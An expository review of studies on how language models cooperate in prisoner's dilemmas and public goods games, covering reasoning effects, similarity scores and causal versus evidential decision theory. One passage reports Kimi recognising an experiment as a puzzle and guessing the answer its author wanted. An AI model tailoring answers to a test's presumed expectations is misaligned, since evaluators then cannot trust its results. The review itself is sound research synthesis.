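According to the abstract of *CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues, recent models defect consistently "with or without reasoning enabled". This is true, but the evidence for defection without reasoning is thin because it comes only from Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning off. They asked every other model to think step by step. They count Qwen3-30B Instruct as a non-reasoning model because it has no built-in reasoning, but it wrote a chain of thought before each choice. Its defection is what one would expect from Li and Shirado's earlier finding that a closely related Qwen model always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma without reasoning and never did with it.

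Kundu and colleagues tested a wider range of models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20, but every model in their study reasoned in writing and had the same goal.

### What the instruction changes

If the prompt doesn't state a goal, reasoning may change which goal guides a model's choice. Telling the model to maximise points largely prevents this, so it is more likely to make the same choice with and without reasoning.

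GPT-4o appears in both studies, which helps separate the effect of newer models from the effect of new prompts. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated in 95 of 100 trials when it was neither asked to reason nor given a goal. In *CoopEval*, where it was asked to reason and given a goal, it cooperated about half the time, although the payoffs were the same apart from their scale. Some of the difference between the 2025 and 2026 results must therefore come from the experiments. The models also differ, since the newer ones cooperated far less than GPT-4o under identical *CoopEval* instructions.

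That change need not mean that newer models are less generous, because part of GPT-4o's cooperation in *CoopEval* looks like a strategic mistake that newer models no longer make. Tewolde and colleagues saw GPT-4o identify one option as dominant but still spread its percentages across both to "stay unpredictable". Unpredictability is useful in a game like rock-paper-scissors, but in a prisoner's dilemma it only lowers the player's score.

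The newer models also cooperated when the rules made cooperation profitable. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, players could first agree on contracts to pay each other depending on their choices. The average payoff rose to 1.84 points, which corresponds to a cooperation rate of 84 per cent because the payments cancel out between the players. With reasoning off in both games, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.17 points in the plain game and 2.00 with contracts, the same as for constant mutual cooperation. Its direct answers evidently responded to the payoffs rather than following a fixed habit of defecting.

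Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on reasoning traces, including models that do not reason before answering. If so, models that answer directly may have learned conclusions that older models reached only by writing out their reasoning. *CoopEval* does not test this, and the instruction to maximise points could alone explain why Gemini defects when it answers directly.

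Models also cooperated more when there might be future rounds. Tewolde and colleagues kept the same six models and the same goal but gave each round an 80 per cent chance of leading to another. The average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma was 1.77 points, which corresponds to cooperation in about 77 per cent of choices, against 10 per cent in the one-shot game. Given the size of this change, the uncertain future in Li and Shirado's prompt may also have affected their models' choices.

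Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices also differed between studies. It defected in *CoopEval*'s one-shot dilemmas, but Affonso found that it cooperated in every opening round of ten-round games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same, and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of opening rounds. Affonso's sample prompt includes the number of rounds but no goal. An opening round differs from a one-shot game because defecting can hurt a player in later rounds. Still, these results show that recent models do not always defect when they see the payoffs of a dilemma.

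Some open-weight models cooperate even when they don't keep the same partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares people and models in games where partners either stayed the same or changed between rounds. Changing partners makes each round more like a one-shot game. Under that condition, people cooperated in 28.5 per cent of decisions, a Gemma model in 88 per cent and a Qwen model in 100 per cent.

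Neither Li and Shirado nor Tewolde and colleagues gathered direct answers from recent models in a game that was clearly one-shot and had no stated goal. Comparing such answers with those given after reasoning would show whether the 2025 gap has closed. Researchers could still make this comparison with models whose reasoning they can switch off, and with open-weight models they can force to answer directly.

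### When direct and reasoned answers differ

Let c be a model's cooperation rate in direct answers. Suppose that reasoning turns a share a of its cooperative answers into defections, and a share b of its defections into cooperation. The cooperation rate after reasoning is then c(1 − a) + (1 − c)b, and the effect of reasoning is

(1 − c)b − ca.

Reasoning can lower cooperation only through the second term, which is zero if the model never cooperates when it answers without reasoning. In a one-shot dilemma where defection dominates, b is probably small, because a self-interested player gains nothing by switching to cooperation. If b is zero, the effect is −ca.

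| Prisoner's dilemma | c | a, if b is zero | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.00 | 1.00 | −100 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 0.96 | 0.97 | −93 points |
| GPT-4o / o1 | 0.95 | 0.83 | −79 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.04 | −4 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 0.03 | 1.00 | −3 points |

Reasoning had almost the same effect on Claude and DeepSeek, but for opposite reasons. Claude gave many cooperative answers without reasoning, and reasoning overturned very few of them. DeepSeek-V3 gave only three, and DeepSeek-R1 retained none of them. With so few answers, the true value of a for DeepSeek could be well below 1. In *CoopEval*, c was close to zero for Gemini 3 Flash, so the comparison provides almost no information about a.

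Reasoning can lower a model's cooperation only if the model cooperates when it answers directly. Even then it doesn't always do so, and the share of cooperative answers it reverses can vary between games for the same model. In the repeated games of *The Memory Curse*, Llama-3.3-70B often cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, with or without a chain of thought. But in the trust game, reasoning lowered its cooperation by 93.1 points.

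Neither Li and Shirado nor Tewolde and colleagues report that reasoning clearly raised cooperation in a one-shot dilemma where defection is the dominant strategy. Games with different incentives offer better candidates for such an effect. In the repeated games of *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), reasoning models always cooperated in a harmony game, where cooperating is also best for the individual, while models without reasoning did not always cooperate. Affonso found that DeepSeek-R1 cooperated in 36.6 per cent of decisions in repeated games, compared with 31.0 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. But DeepSeek-V3 also wrote visible text while choosing, so this result does not compare reasoning with answering directly.

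When reasoning makes no difference in a one-shot dilemma, the model may have kept cooperating when it reasoned, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly did, or it may have already been defecting without reasoning. To test whether reasoning still moves a recent model towards defection, an experimenter first needs a one-shot prompt on which that model cooperates when it answers directly. Removing the instruction to maximise points would be the obvious first change to try.

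## Games against a player who reasons alike

A model that defects in an ordinary one-shot prisoner's dilemma may cooperate if it is told that the other player reasons much as it does. In an August 2026 study, Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar the other player's reasoning was to their own. Six went from never cooperating to always cooperating as the stated similarity rose from 0 to 100 per cent, although their instructions were still to maximise their own points.

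The earlier dominance calculation used a single probability that the partner cooperates. If the two players reason alike, the calculation needs two probabilities, because the player's own choice is evidence about the partner's. Let x be the probability that the partner cooperates if the player cooperates, and y the probability that the partner cooperates if the player defects. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the expected payoff is 2x for cooperating and 3y + (1 − y) = 1 + 2y for defecting. Cooperating has the higher conditional expected payoff when x − y is more than one half.

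The payoff table is unchanged, so defecting still earns 1 point more whatever the partner chooses. Decision theorists disagree about whether a player should act on that fact or on the conditional expectation.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks options by what each would cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks them by the outcome a player should expect given each choice. The theories agree when the players choose independently, because one player's choice then neither causes the other's nor provides evidence about it.

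They disagree when a model plays against a copy of itself. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note about training a model on such games, uses the game above with 1 point subtracted from every payoff, which gives payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. A model that follows CDT reasons that it can't influence its copy and gains a point by defecting whatever the copy does, so it defects. A model that follows EDT reasons that cooperating is evidence that models like it usually cooperate. It expects about 1 point if it cooperates and about 0 if it defects, so it cooperates.

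The best-known example of the disagreement is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A person can take just a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the person would take both. CDT recommends taking both, since this adds $1,000 whatever the closed box contains. EDT recommends taking only the closed box, since people who do so nearly always find the $1,000,000.

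In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor is right with probability r, a person who takes one box can expect 1,000,000r dollars and a person who takes both can expect 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − r). Taking one box has the higher expectation when r is above 50.05 per cent, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. Heighn's *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a version of the copy game with the same sums. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, and a lone defector gets $1,001,000 while the other gets nothing. If r is now the probability that the twin makes the same choice, cooperating has the same expected payoff as taking one box, and defecting has the same expected payoff as taking both.

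Defenders of CDT point out that the money is either already in the closed box or not, and that a friend who could see inside would advise taking both boxes in either case. Defenders of EDT reply that people who take one box end up richer, and that a theory of rational choice should not keep making its followers poor. Defenders of CDT answer that the predictor rewards people who are disposed to take one box, and that nobody can earn this reward by choosing differently once the contents are set.

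The usual counterexample to EDT is the smoking lesion. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both the urge to smoke and cancer. Smoking is then evidence of cancer but doesn't cause it, so EDT seems to recommend that people who enjoy smoking give it up, even though quitting wouldn't lower their risk of cancer. Many defenders of EDT deny that it recommends this. They argue that the urge to smoke is already evidence of the lesion, and that acting on the urge adds no further evidence.

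Functional decision theory (FDT), a newer proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats a choice as the output of a procedure and recommends the output that would have the best results wherever that procedure runs. Since a copy runs the same procedure, FDT recommends cooperating with it. FDT also recommends taking one box, but it gives the same answer as CDT on smoking. Kundu and colleagues ask which kind of reasoning describes what language models do, and do not try to settle which theory an ideal agent would follow.

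### How much similarity is enough

A similarity score has to be turned into values of x and y before a player can calculate anything. Many models in the study read a score of s as the chance that the other player makes the same choice. Otherwise, they assumed, the other player chooses independently. Call the chance that this independent player cooperates q. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the expected points are:

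- from cooperating, 2s + 2(1 − s)q
- from defecting, s + (1 − s)(3q + 1 − q) = 1 + 2(1 − s)q

The difference is 2s − 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50 per cent. The value of q makes no difference.

This convenient result depends on the payoffs. With 5, 3, 1 and 0, another common choice, the expected points are:

- from cooperating, 3s + 3(1 − s)q
- from defecting, s + (1 − s)(5q + 1 − q) = 1 + 4(1 − s)q

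The difference is now 3s − 1 − (1 − s)q, and the threshold for cooperating is s = (1 + q)/(3 + q). The threshold rises from one third when the independent player always defects (q = 0) to one half when it always cooperates (q = 1), because a player gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector. In the 3, 2, 1, 0 game the gain is 1 in both cases, so q cancels out.

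In a few answers, models instead assumed that a partner who did not make the same choice would make the opposite one. Then x = s and y = 1 − s, so with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the condition x − y > 1/2 becomes s > 3/4.

| If the partner does not copy the player's choice, it | Threshold with 3, 2, 1, 0 | Threshold with 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 50 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Always cooperates | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
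| Makes the opposite choice | 75 per cent | 71 per cent |

Two models that both maximise conditional expected points can make different choices at a stated similarity of 60 per cent if one treats that figure as the probability that the other player copies its choice, and the other treats it as the probability that the two players' choices match.

Even a perfect copy may not be similar enough for EDT to recommend cooperating. Two copies with the same prompt have the same probability of cooperating, but language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the copies can still choose differently. If a model knew that it cooperates 60 per cent of the time, its own choice would give it no new information about the copy. Both x and y would be 0.6, and EDT would recommend defecting, as CDT does. The choice is evidence only if the model is unsure how often it cooperates. If it thought every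 rate between 0 and 100 per cent equally likely, x would be 2/3 and y would be 1/3, and the difference would still be too small. If it thought that models like it either always cooperate or never do, x − y would be 1, and EDT would recommend cooperating.

### Nine models and a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues first told models only that they were some percentage similar to their opponent. The models interpreted this in at least three incompatible ways, so the researchers revised the wording until one interpretation predominated. In the final prompt, they defined the percentage as a measure of how closely the two players' reasoning and conclusions match on a shared strategic problem. They also told the models that both players were independently maximising their own points and that the other player saw the same information.

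The researchers tested similarity scores from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, collecting ten answers from each model at each score. In one comparison condition they left similarity out of the prompt, and in another they mentioned a score but said it was unavailable. When similarity was left out, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected.

| Model | Cooperation as stated similarity rises from 0 to 100 per cent |
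|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From never to always, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From never to always, over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From never to always |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Up to 70 per cent at a score of 80, then back to 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both options throughout, with a slow rise |

The first six models reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. That is above the 50 per cent threshold, but ten answers per step are too few to show exactly where a model switches. If each answer were a plain choice, 7 cooperative answers out of 10 would be consistent with a true rate from 40 to 89 per cent. Claude Haiku's fall from 70 per cent to zero is too large to be due to chance.

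Changing the payoffs gave a better test of the threshold. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or by 10 leaves the threshold at 50 per cent, and the models behaved much as before. Adding 3 points to a player's payoff whenever the other player cooperates lowers the threshold to 20 per cent, and adding 8 or 9 would lower it to about 10. In the two versions with larger benefits from cooperation, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma came close to full cooperation once scores reached 10 to 30 per cent. Claude Haiku also began to cooperate at lower scores, though it still cooperated less at the highest ones, and GPT-5.4 mini kept defecting.

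The same formula did much worse in the public goods game. In the three-player version, a player loses half a point by contributing and gains half a point for each of the other two who contributes because they reason alike. With a similarity of s to each of them, the expected gain is s, so the threshold is again 50 per cent. But only Gemini contributed at high rates above that threshold. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 per cent of the time, Gemma contributed only at a score of 100 per cent, and Claude Haiku stopped contributing altogether. Kundu and colleagues suggest that models may be discouraged because, at a score of 50 per cent, the chance of both others following suit is only 25 per cent. That is a poor reason to hold back in this game, because each player who follows suit adds half a point whether or not the other does.

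The wording also affected some models' choices. The researchers replaced "similar" with "different" or "dissimilar" and reversed the numbers, so "80 per cent similar" became "20 per cent different". Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini behaved much as before. But Gemma now cooperated only when the stated difference was zero, and Claude Haiku defected at every level.

### When the score is noise

A similarity score gives a follower of EDT a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about how the other player will choose in this game. Kundu and colleagues tested this by telling five of the models where the score came from. Some scores supposedly came from moral dilemmas, expert-level exam questions or personality questionnaires. Others came from sequences of die rolls or coin tosses that an outside process had assigned to each player, which carry no information about anyone's decisions.

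Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated when given high similarity scores, even ones generated by dice or coins. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified the scores as noise, but when the score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. In the earlier test, Gemini, Grok and Qwen had also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some of the cooperation is therefore a response to the word "similarity" or to its prominence in the prompt, and conditional payoffs cannot justify it.

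Claude Haiku's odd drop in cooperation at near-perfect similarity also depended on whether the prompt named a source for the similarity score. With a named source, its cooperation rose steadily with similarity and stayed high from about 60 per cent upwards. The drop was therefore specific to one prompt and may be weak evidence of how Haiku generally treats copies.

In a further experiment, the models themselves estimated how similar they were to another model after reading its answers, its written reasoning or both. They then played the prisoner's dilemma knowing only the resulting score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, models often gave different answers, and a score based on simple agreement led to an average payoff of 1.016 points, or about 2 per cent cooperation. When the models judged similarity from each other's answers and reasoning, the average rose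 to 1.623 points, or about 62 per cent cooperation.

Models consistently judged the other player as less similar to themselves when they saw only its answers and not its reasoning. A chain of thought can therefore affect cooperation by both the model that writes it and the model that reads it. Models tend to write about problems in the same style, and a model that mistakes this for deciding in the same way may trust a partner that goes on to defect.

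### More reasoning, sharper switches

Nearly all of these results come from models that reasoned before choosing, usually at a low effort setting. Kundu and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by running Gemini 3 Flash at four settings. At the lowest, they turned off its built-in reasoning and asked only for a decision.

Gemini behaved broadly the same way at all four settings. The only noticeable difference was how abruptly it switched from defecting to cooperating. The switch was most gradual at low effort and very sharp at high effort, where Gemini defected below 50 per cent and cooperated above it, matching the result of the calculation.

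A model that switches gradually from defection to cooperation as the score rises will sometimes cooperate below the threshold, defect above it, or both. More reasoning removed these departures, so it can lower the cooperation rate at scores below the threshold and raise it at scores above. An average over all the scores might show no effect.

When Gemini answered directly, without writing out its reasoning, it still defected at low scores and cooperated at high ones, so a chain of thought is not necessary for this kind of choice. Gemini may carry out a rough version of the calculation inside the network, or it may have learned from its training text that people cooperate with players like themselves. Ten answers per score from a single model are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Kundu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with GPT-5.4 mini, so it is unclear whether more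 reasoning effort would have changed that model's constant defection.

### Opposite choices from the same prompt

Kundu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, check each reasoning trace for 17 possible justifications. Maximising one's own payoff was an important justification for every model at every score, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Superrationality became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96 per cent of traces. This is Douglas Hofstadter's term for the idea that players in identical positions will reason to the same choice and should make the choice that is best if everyone makes it.

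Counting the justifications in the traces cannot establish whether the traces are accurate. If they are, the similarity signal changed the models' estimate of what the other player would do but did not make them more generous. They cooperated because they expected it to earn them more points.

At 80 per cent similarity, two answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 used the same facts to support different choices. In the answer that chose to cooperate, the model reasoned that the other player had an 80 per cent chance of reaching the same conclusion. It calculated an expected 1.6 points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. The second figure is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3, so the model had assumed that a partner who disagreed would make the opposite choice. On that assumption, cooperating has the higher expected score only when similarity is above 75 per cent, a threshold that 80 per cent only just exceeds.

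In the other answer, Claude Haiku noted that both players were rational, saw the same payoffs and had the same dominant option. It concluded that they would both choose that option, and defected.

Both answers rely on the players' similarity, but at different points. The cooperating answer leaves Claude Haiku's own choice open and works out what the partner would probably do in each case. The defecting answer first settles the choice by dominance, then uses similarity only to predict that the partner will defect too. When similarity is applied in that order, more of it makes mutual defection more certain. At 100 per cent similarity, both Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini wrote that players who reason identically would both see that defecting is dominant. A follower of CDT would find nothing wrong with this, since the prediction about the partner is correct.

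Kimi K2.6 also gave opposite answers at a score of exactly 50 per cent, where the two options have the same conditional expected payoff. In one answer it defected because defecting had the better worst case and would still be right if the similarity were slightly overstated. In the other it cooperated because similarity made mutual cooperation attainable. Since the expected payoffs are equal at this score, a model can apply the formula perfectly and still choose on other grounds.

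*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* includes a longer trace from Kimi. Kimi played one of two vendors who could hold their prices or slash them, and was told that the other vendor was an instance of the same model reading the same sheet. It began with the dominance argument and concluded that both would slash. It then considered that an identical model would write whatever it wrote, and changed its mind. It returned to the dominance argument, then changed its mind again and chose to hold.

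Partway through, Kimi also wrote that "Many similar LLM prompt engineering puzzles are designed to elicit this cooperation". It had recognised the type of problem and guessed which answer the author wanted. Any experiment that announces a similarity score as a twist could prompt the same guess. Some models may cooperate because they take the twist as a hint, which would also help explain why scores from dice and coins worked.

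### Attitudes to Newcomb-like problems

A model's choice in these games might follow from a general view about decision theory. Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues built a dataset to measure such views, *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), now also known as DTBench. It includes capability questions with agreed answers, such as what EDT would recommend, and attitude questions about what the model itself would do or endorse. The research note on Kimi uses 130 attitude questions, and the answer to each can agree with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither.

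More capable models tend to give answers closer to EDT. Kundu and colleagues quote a similar finding from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, that greater capability "was correlated with attitudes" more favourable to EDT. If this pattern held when models play games, more capable models would cooperate more with copies of themselves. Kundu and colleagues did not test Opus 4.7, and the Claude model they tested, Haiku 4.5, is much smaller.

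The correlation is also weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in training. The dataset's developers have looked at attitudes across reasoning effort levels in recent models, but found the results too noisy to interpret because extra effort barely improved scores on the capability questions.

A high EDT score also doesn't mean that a model endorses EDT. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on the model, reports that Opus 4.7 denies endorsing EDT when asked directly. The review suggests that the score reflects some other pattern of decisions, such as FDT, which agrees with EDT on almost every question in the dataset. Cooper examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 departed from the EDT answer and set aside those that also measure something else. EDT and FDT recommend the same answer on 13 of the remaining 17, so a preference for FDT can't explain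 those 13 departures.

One of the questions Cooper set aside shows how hard attitudes are to measure. In it, an AI assistant notices that a program will produce an agent that behaves more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the model must decide whether the assistant has to warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered no every time. That counts as the CDT answer, but a firm believer in EDT could also think that no warning was necessary.

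Training can change these attitudes. The note's researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on games against copies of itself, comparing its answers in groups of 16. Each answer earned its average payoff against the other 15, and training made answers with above-average payoffs more likely. If 8 of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors and averages −0.07 points, while each defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and averages 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, even though each answer would earn 1 point if all 16 cooperated and nothing if all 16 defected.

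After 70 steps of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory when asked an open question. On the attitude questions, 24 answers changed from fitting only EDT to fitting only CDT, and 2 changed the other way. Asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, Kimi said yes in none of 20 answers before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards.

The experiment made the effect as easy to observe as possible, and commercial models are unlikely to train on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. But it shows that training that rewards a choice in such a game can also produce the model's argument for that choice. When a model argues from dominance that it should defect, that reasoning may have become common because it led to defection.

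### Inferring similarity from past play

Outside an experiment, a model will rarely receive a similarity score and will have to judge the similarity from what it knows about the other player. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that models planning their moves in simple social dilemmas consistently settled into stable cooperation, although classical game theory predicts that everyone will defect.

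They explain this with a theoretical model called an embedded Bayesian agent. The agent predicts its own future actions as well as events around it, and it is uncertain about how it makes decisions. If it has found that a partner behaves like itself, its own deliberation is evidence about the partner, so as it comes to favour cooperating, it also comes to expect the partner to cooperate. This requires uncertainty, as in the example of the perfect copy, because an agent that already knew exactly how often it cooperates would learn nothing from its own choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) introduced the framework and showed that such agents can cooperate in ways that agents that treat their decisions as separate from the world cannot.

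An older proposal gives even a follower of CDT a reason to cooperate. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each agent chooses a policy, which could be a piece of code, that selects an action based on how different the two agents' policies are. An agent that switches to a less cooperative policy changes this difference, and the other agent can respond to the change, so the choice of policy can causally influence the other agent's action. In the experiments by Kundu and colleagues, the score was fixed before either model chose, so only evidential reasoning could make it a reason to cooperate.

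According to Kundu and colleagues, the models studied by Meulemans and colleagues had a record of earlier play in their prompts, which may explain why the findings seem to conflict with the near-universal defection of recent models in one-shot games. Some models saw the full history of their own games with the partner, while others saw how they and the partner had each played against the same third parties. A model that sees its direct history with a partner may cooperate to repay earlier cooperation. Two models that have only played the same third parties have nothing to repay, so their cooperation is better evidence that models infer similarity and act on it.

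## Repeated games

In a repeated game, the same players play several rounds, so others may punish a player's defection in the next round. Reasoning can therefore give a self-interested model grounds to cooperate as well as to defect. Experiments have found effects ranging from large to almost zero. Groups of o1 players gained less than a fifth as many points over ten rounds as groups of GPT-4o players. But turning on Claude Haiku 4.5's thinking mode changed its cooperation rate in repeated games by only half a percentage point.

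### What a defection costs later

Take a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, in which each round has a 70 per cent chance of leading to another. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. A player who always cooperates can expect

3 + 3(0.7) + 3(0.7)² + … = 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10 points.

A player who defects at once gets 5 points, followed by 1 point in every later round. The expected total is

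5 + 0.7/(1 − 0.7) = 7.33 points.

Permanent cooperation earns 2.67 points more, even though defecting is dominant in any single round. In general, cooperating is at least as good when the chance of another round is at least (T − R)/(T − P). This threshold is one half for both these payoffs and Li and Shirado's.

A more forgiving partner makes defection more tempting. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, a player can score 5 points by defecting once, score 0 by cooperating while the partner retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. The expected total is 5 + 0 + 0.49 × 10 = 9.9 points, compared with 10 for cooperating throughout.

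Players also rarely know their partner's strategy. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger with probability w and otherwise always defects. Opening with cooperation gains 2.67 points against grim trigger and loses 1 point against a constant defector, so it has a higher expected score than defecting when w is above about 27 per cent. Two models could both calculate correctly and still choose differently because their estimates of w fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

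### A known last round

The case for cooperating weakens when the players know which round is the last. In the last of ten rounds, nobody can punish a defection later, so a self-interested player defects, as in a one-shot game. Both players can foresee this, so nothing they do in round nine will affect round ten, and they should defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to round one.

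The argument works only if each player is confident that the other will follow it. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that selfish players can cooperate until near the end if they think their partner might be someone who reciprocates. People do not fully follow the argument. According to Affonso, 10 to 20 per cent typically still cooperate in the final round.

Affonso told models at the start that they would play ten rounds. The table shows how often five of the models cooperated at the beginning and the end.

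| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 defected only in the last round, which is the first step of backward induction. GPT-5 Nano defected in every round, as full backward induction implies, but a model that treated each round as a separate game would have made the same choices. GPT-4.1 has no built-in reasoning, so a model can learn to defect at the end without it.

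Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated as often in the last round as in the one before. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, since its written reasoning still mentioned fairness in round ten. He concedes, however, that it may just not apply backward induction. This result comes from only 72 games, all against opponents that followed fixed rules.

### Groups of GPT-4o and o1

Li and Shirado formed groups of four players from GPT-4o and o1, in all five possible combinations. Each combination played a ten-round public goods game 100 times. Players received 100 new points every round and saw how many of the others had contributed. The prompts never gave the number of rounds, so players could not reason backward from a known last round.

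Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. These totals appear to count only what a group gained beyond the points it was given. When all four players contribute, a group gains 400 points per round, or 4,000 over ten rounds. If so, GPT-4o contributed about 98 per cent of the time and o1 about 18.5 per cent. These rates are close to the models' one-shot rates of 96 and 20 per cent, so playing ten rounds and seeing each other's choices barely changed how often either model contributed.

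In the mixed groups, GPT-4o players contributed less as the rounds went on, and their contributions fell faster when there were more o1 players. The o1 players contributed slightly more when grouped with GPT-4o players. In evenly mixed groups, cooperation started at 57.5 per cent and settled below 50 per cent.

In these mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds, because under the game's rules players who contribute less always earn more than the others in their group. This doesn't show whether o1 earned more than it would have in a cooperative group. The models' one-shot cooperation rates give a rough estimate of earnings in the first round.

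| Group | Expected points for each GPT-4o | Expected points for each o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Four GPT-4o | 196 | – |
| Three GPT-4o, one o1 | 158 | 234 |
| Two GPT-4o, two o1 | 120 | 196 |

A single o1 player profits from free-riding at first. When a group has two o1 players, each earns no more than a GPT-4o player in a group without o1, and the GPT-4o players lose 76 points each. Once the GPT-4o players start to withhold contributions too, everyone earns less. Li and Shirado conclude that repeated play erodes any advantage o1 has over members of all-GPT-4o groups.

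As in the one-shot games, some of the difference between GPT-4o and o1 could come from training rather than reasoning. Groups of GPT-4o players that wrote out their reasoning would have helped to separate the two causes, but the experiment had none.

### Adding rewards and punishments

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let models choose the rules of a repeated public goods game by joining one of two groups before contributing. In both groups, each model could contribute up to 20 tokens per round, and the game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. In only one group, members could also spend tokens to punish or reward each other. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave its target one.

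Contributing nothing is the dominant option in the group without sanctions. In the group with sanctions, seven punishment tokens would take 21 tokens from a free rider, more than it could save by withholding all 20. A selfish player who expects punishment may therefore do best by contributing.

Llama-3.3-70B, which has no built-in reasoning, contributed about 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed about 5.4. Llama chose the group with sanctions up to 99 per cent of the time and o1-mini 28 per cent. Models without built-in reasoning free-rode in less than 1 per cent of their choices, compared with up to 70 per cent for o1-mini.

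The models showed four patterns. The models whose cooperation grew over time were mostly ones without built-in reasoning. They generally moved to the group with sanctions and used rewards to keep contributions up, whereas people in similar experiments tend to rely on punishment. Reasoning models mostly contributed less and less, hardly changed their contributions, or swung between high and low. When they joined the group with sanctions, they often failed to establish stable enforcement.

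A model's choice of group is hard to separate from its choice of how much to contribute. A model that avoids sanctions joins others that do the same, and then has less reason to contribute. Part of the gap between Llama and o1-mini could therefore come from the groups they joined, and the rest from any of the many differences between two models made by different companies.

### Thinking modes with little effect

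The effect of reasoning looks much less regular in comparisons within a model family. Affonso tested three pairs of standard and thinking models on ten cooperation games, including four variants of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Each cell in the table gives the cooperation rate for the standard version, then the thinking version.

| Pair | All rounds | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
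|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% → 39.3% | 68.5% → 67.9% | 5.1% → 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% → 26.5% | 54.0% → 50.1% | 11.1% → 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 31.0% → 36.6% | 54.8% → 50.7% | 8.8% → 22.8% |

Each version of Claude Haiku played more than 500 games, so the margin of error on the difference is about 5 percentage points. For Gemini it is between 3 and 4 points. Effects as large as those in Li and Shirado's one-shot games would have been obvious.

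DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3 overall, but slightly less after an opponent had cooperated. The increase came largely from R1 continuing to cooperate after an opponent defected, which it did more than twice as often as V3. This makes R1 more forgiving but also easier to exploit.

All the standard versions, including DeepSeek-V3, wrote visible text while deciding, so the results don't show how they would have played if they had answered directly. Adding private reasoning may have little effect on a model's choices when the model already reasons in visible text.

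The average also hides differences between the ten games. In the El Farol bar game, for example, players decide whether to go to a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60 per cent of them go, so neither option is dominant. If reasoning lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and raised it in other games, the pooled rates could look unchanged.

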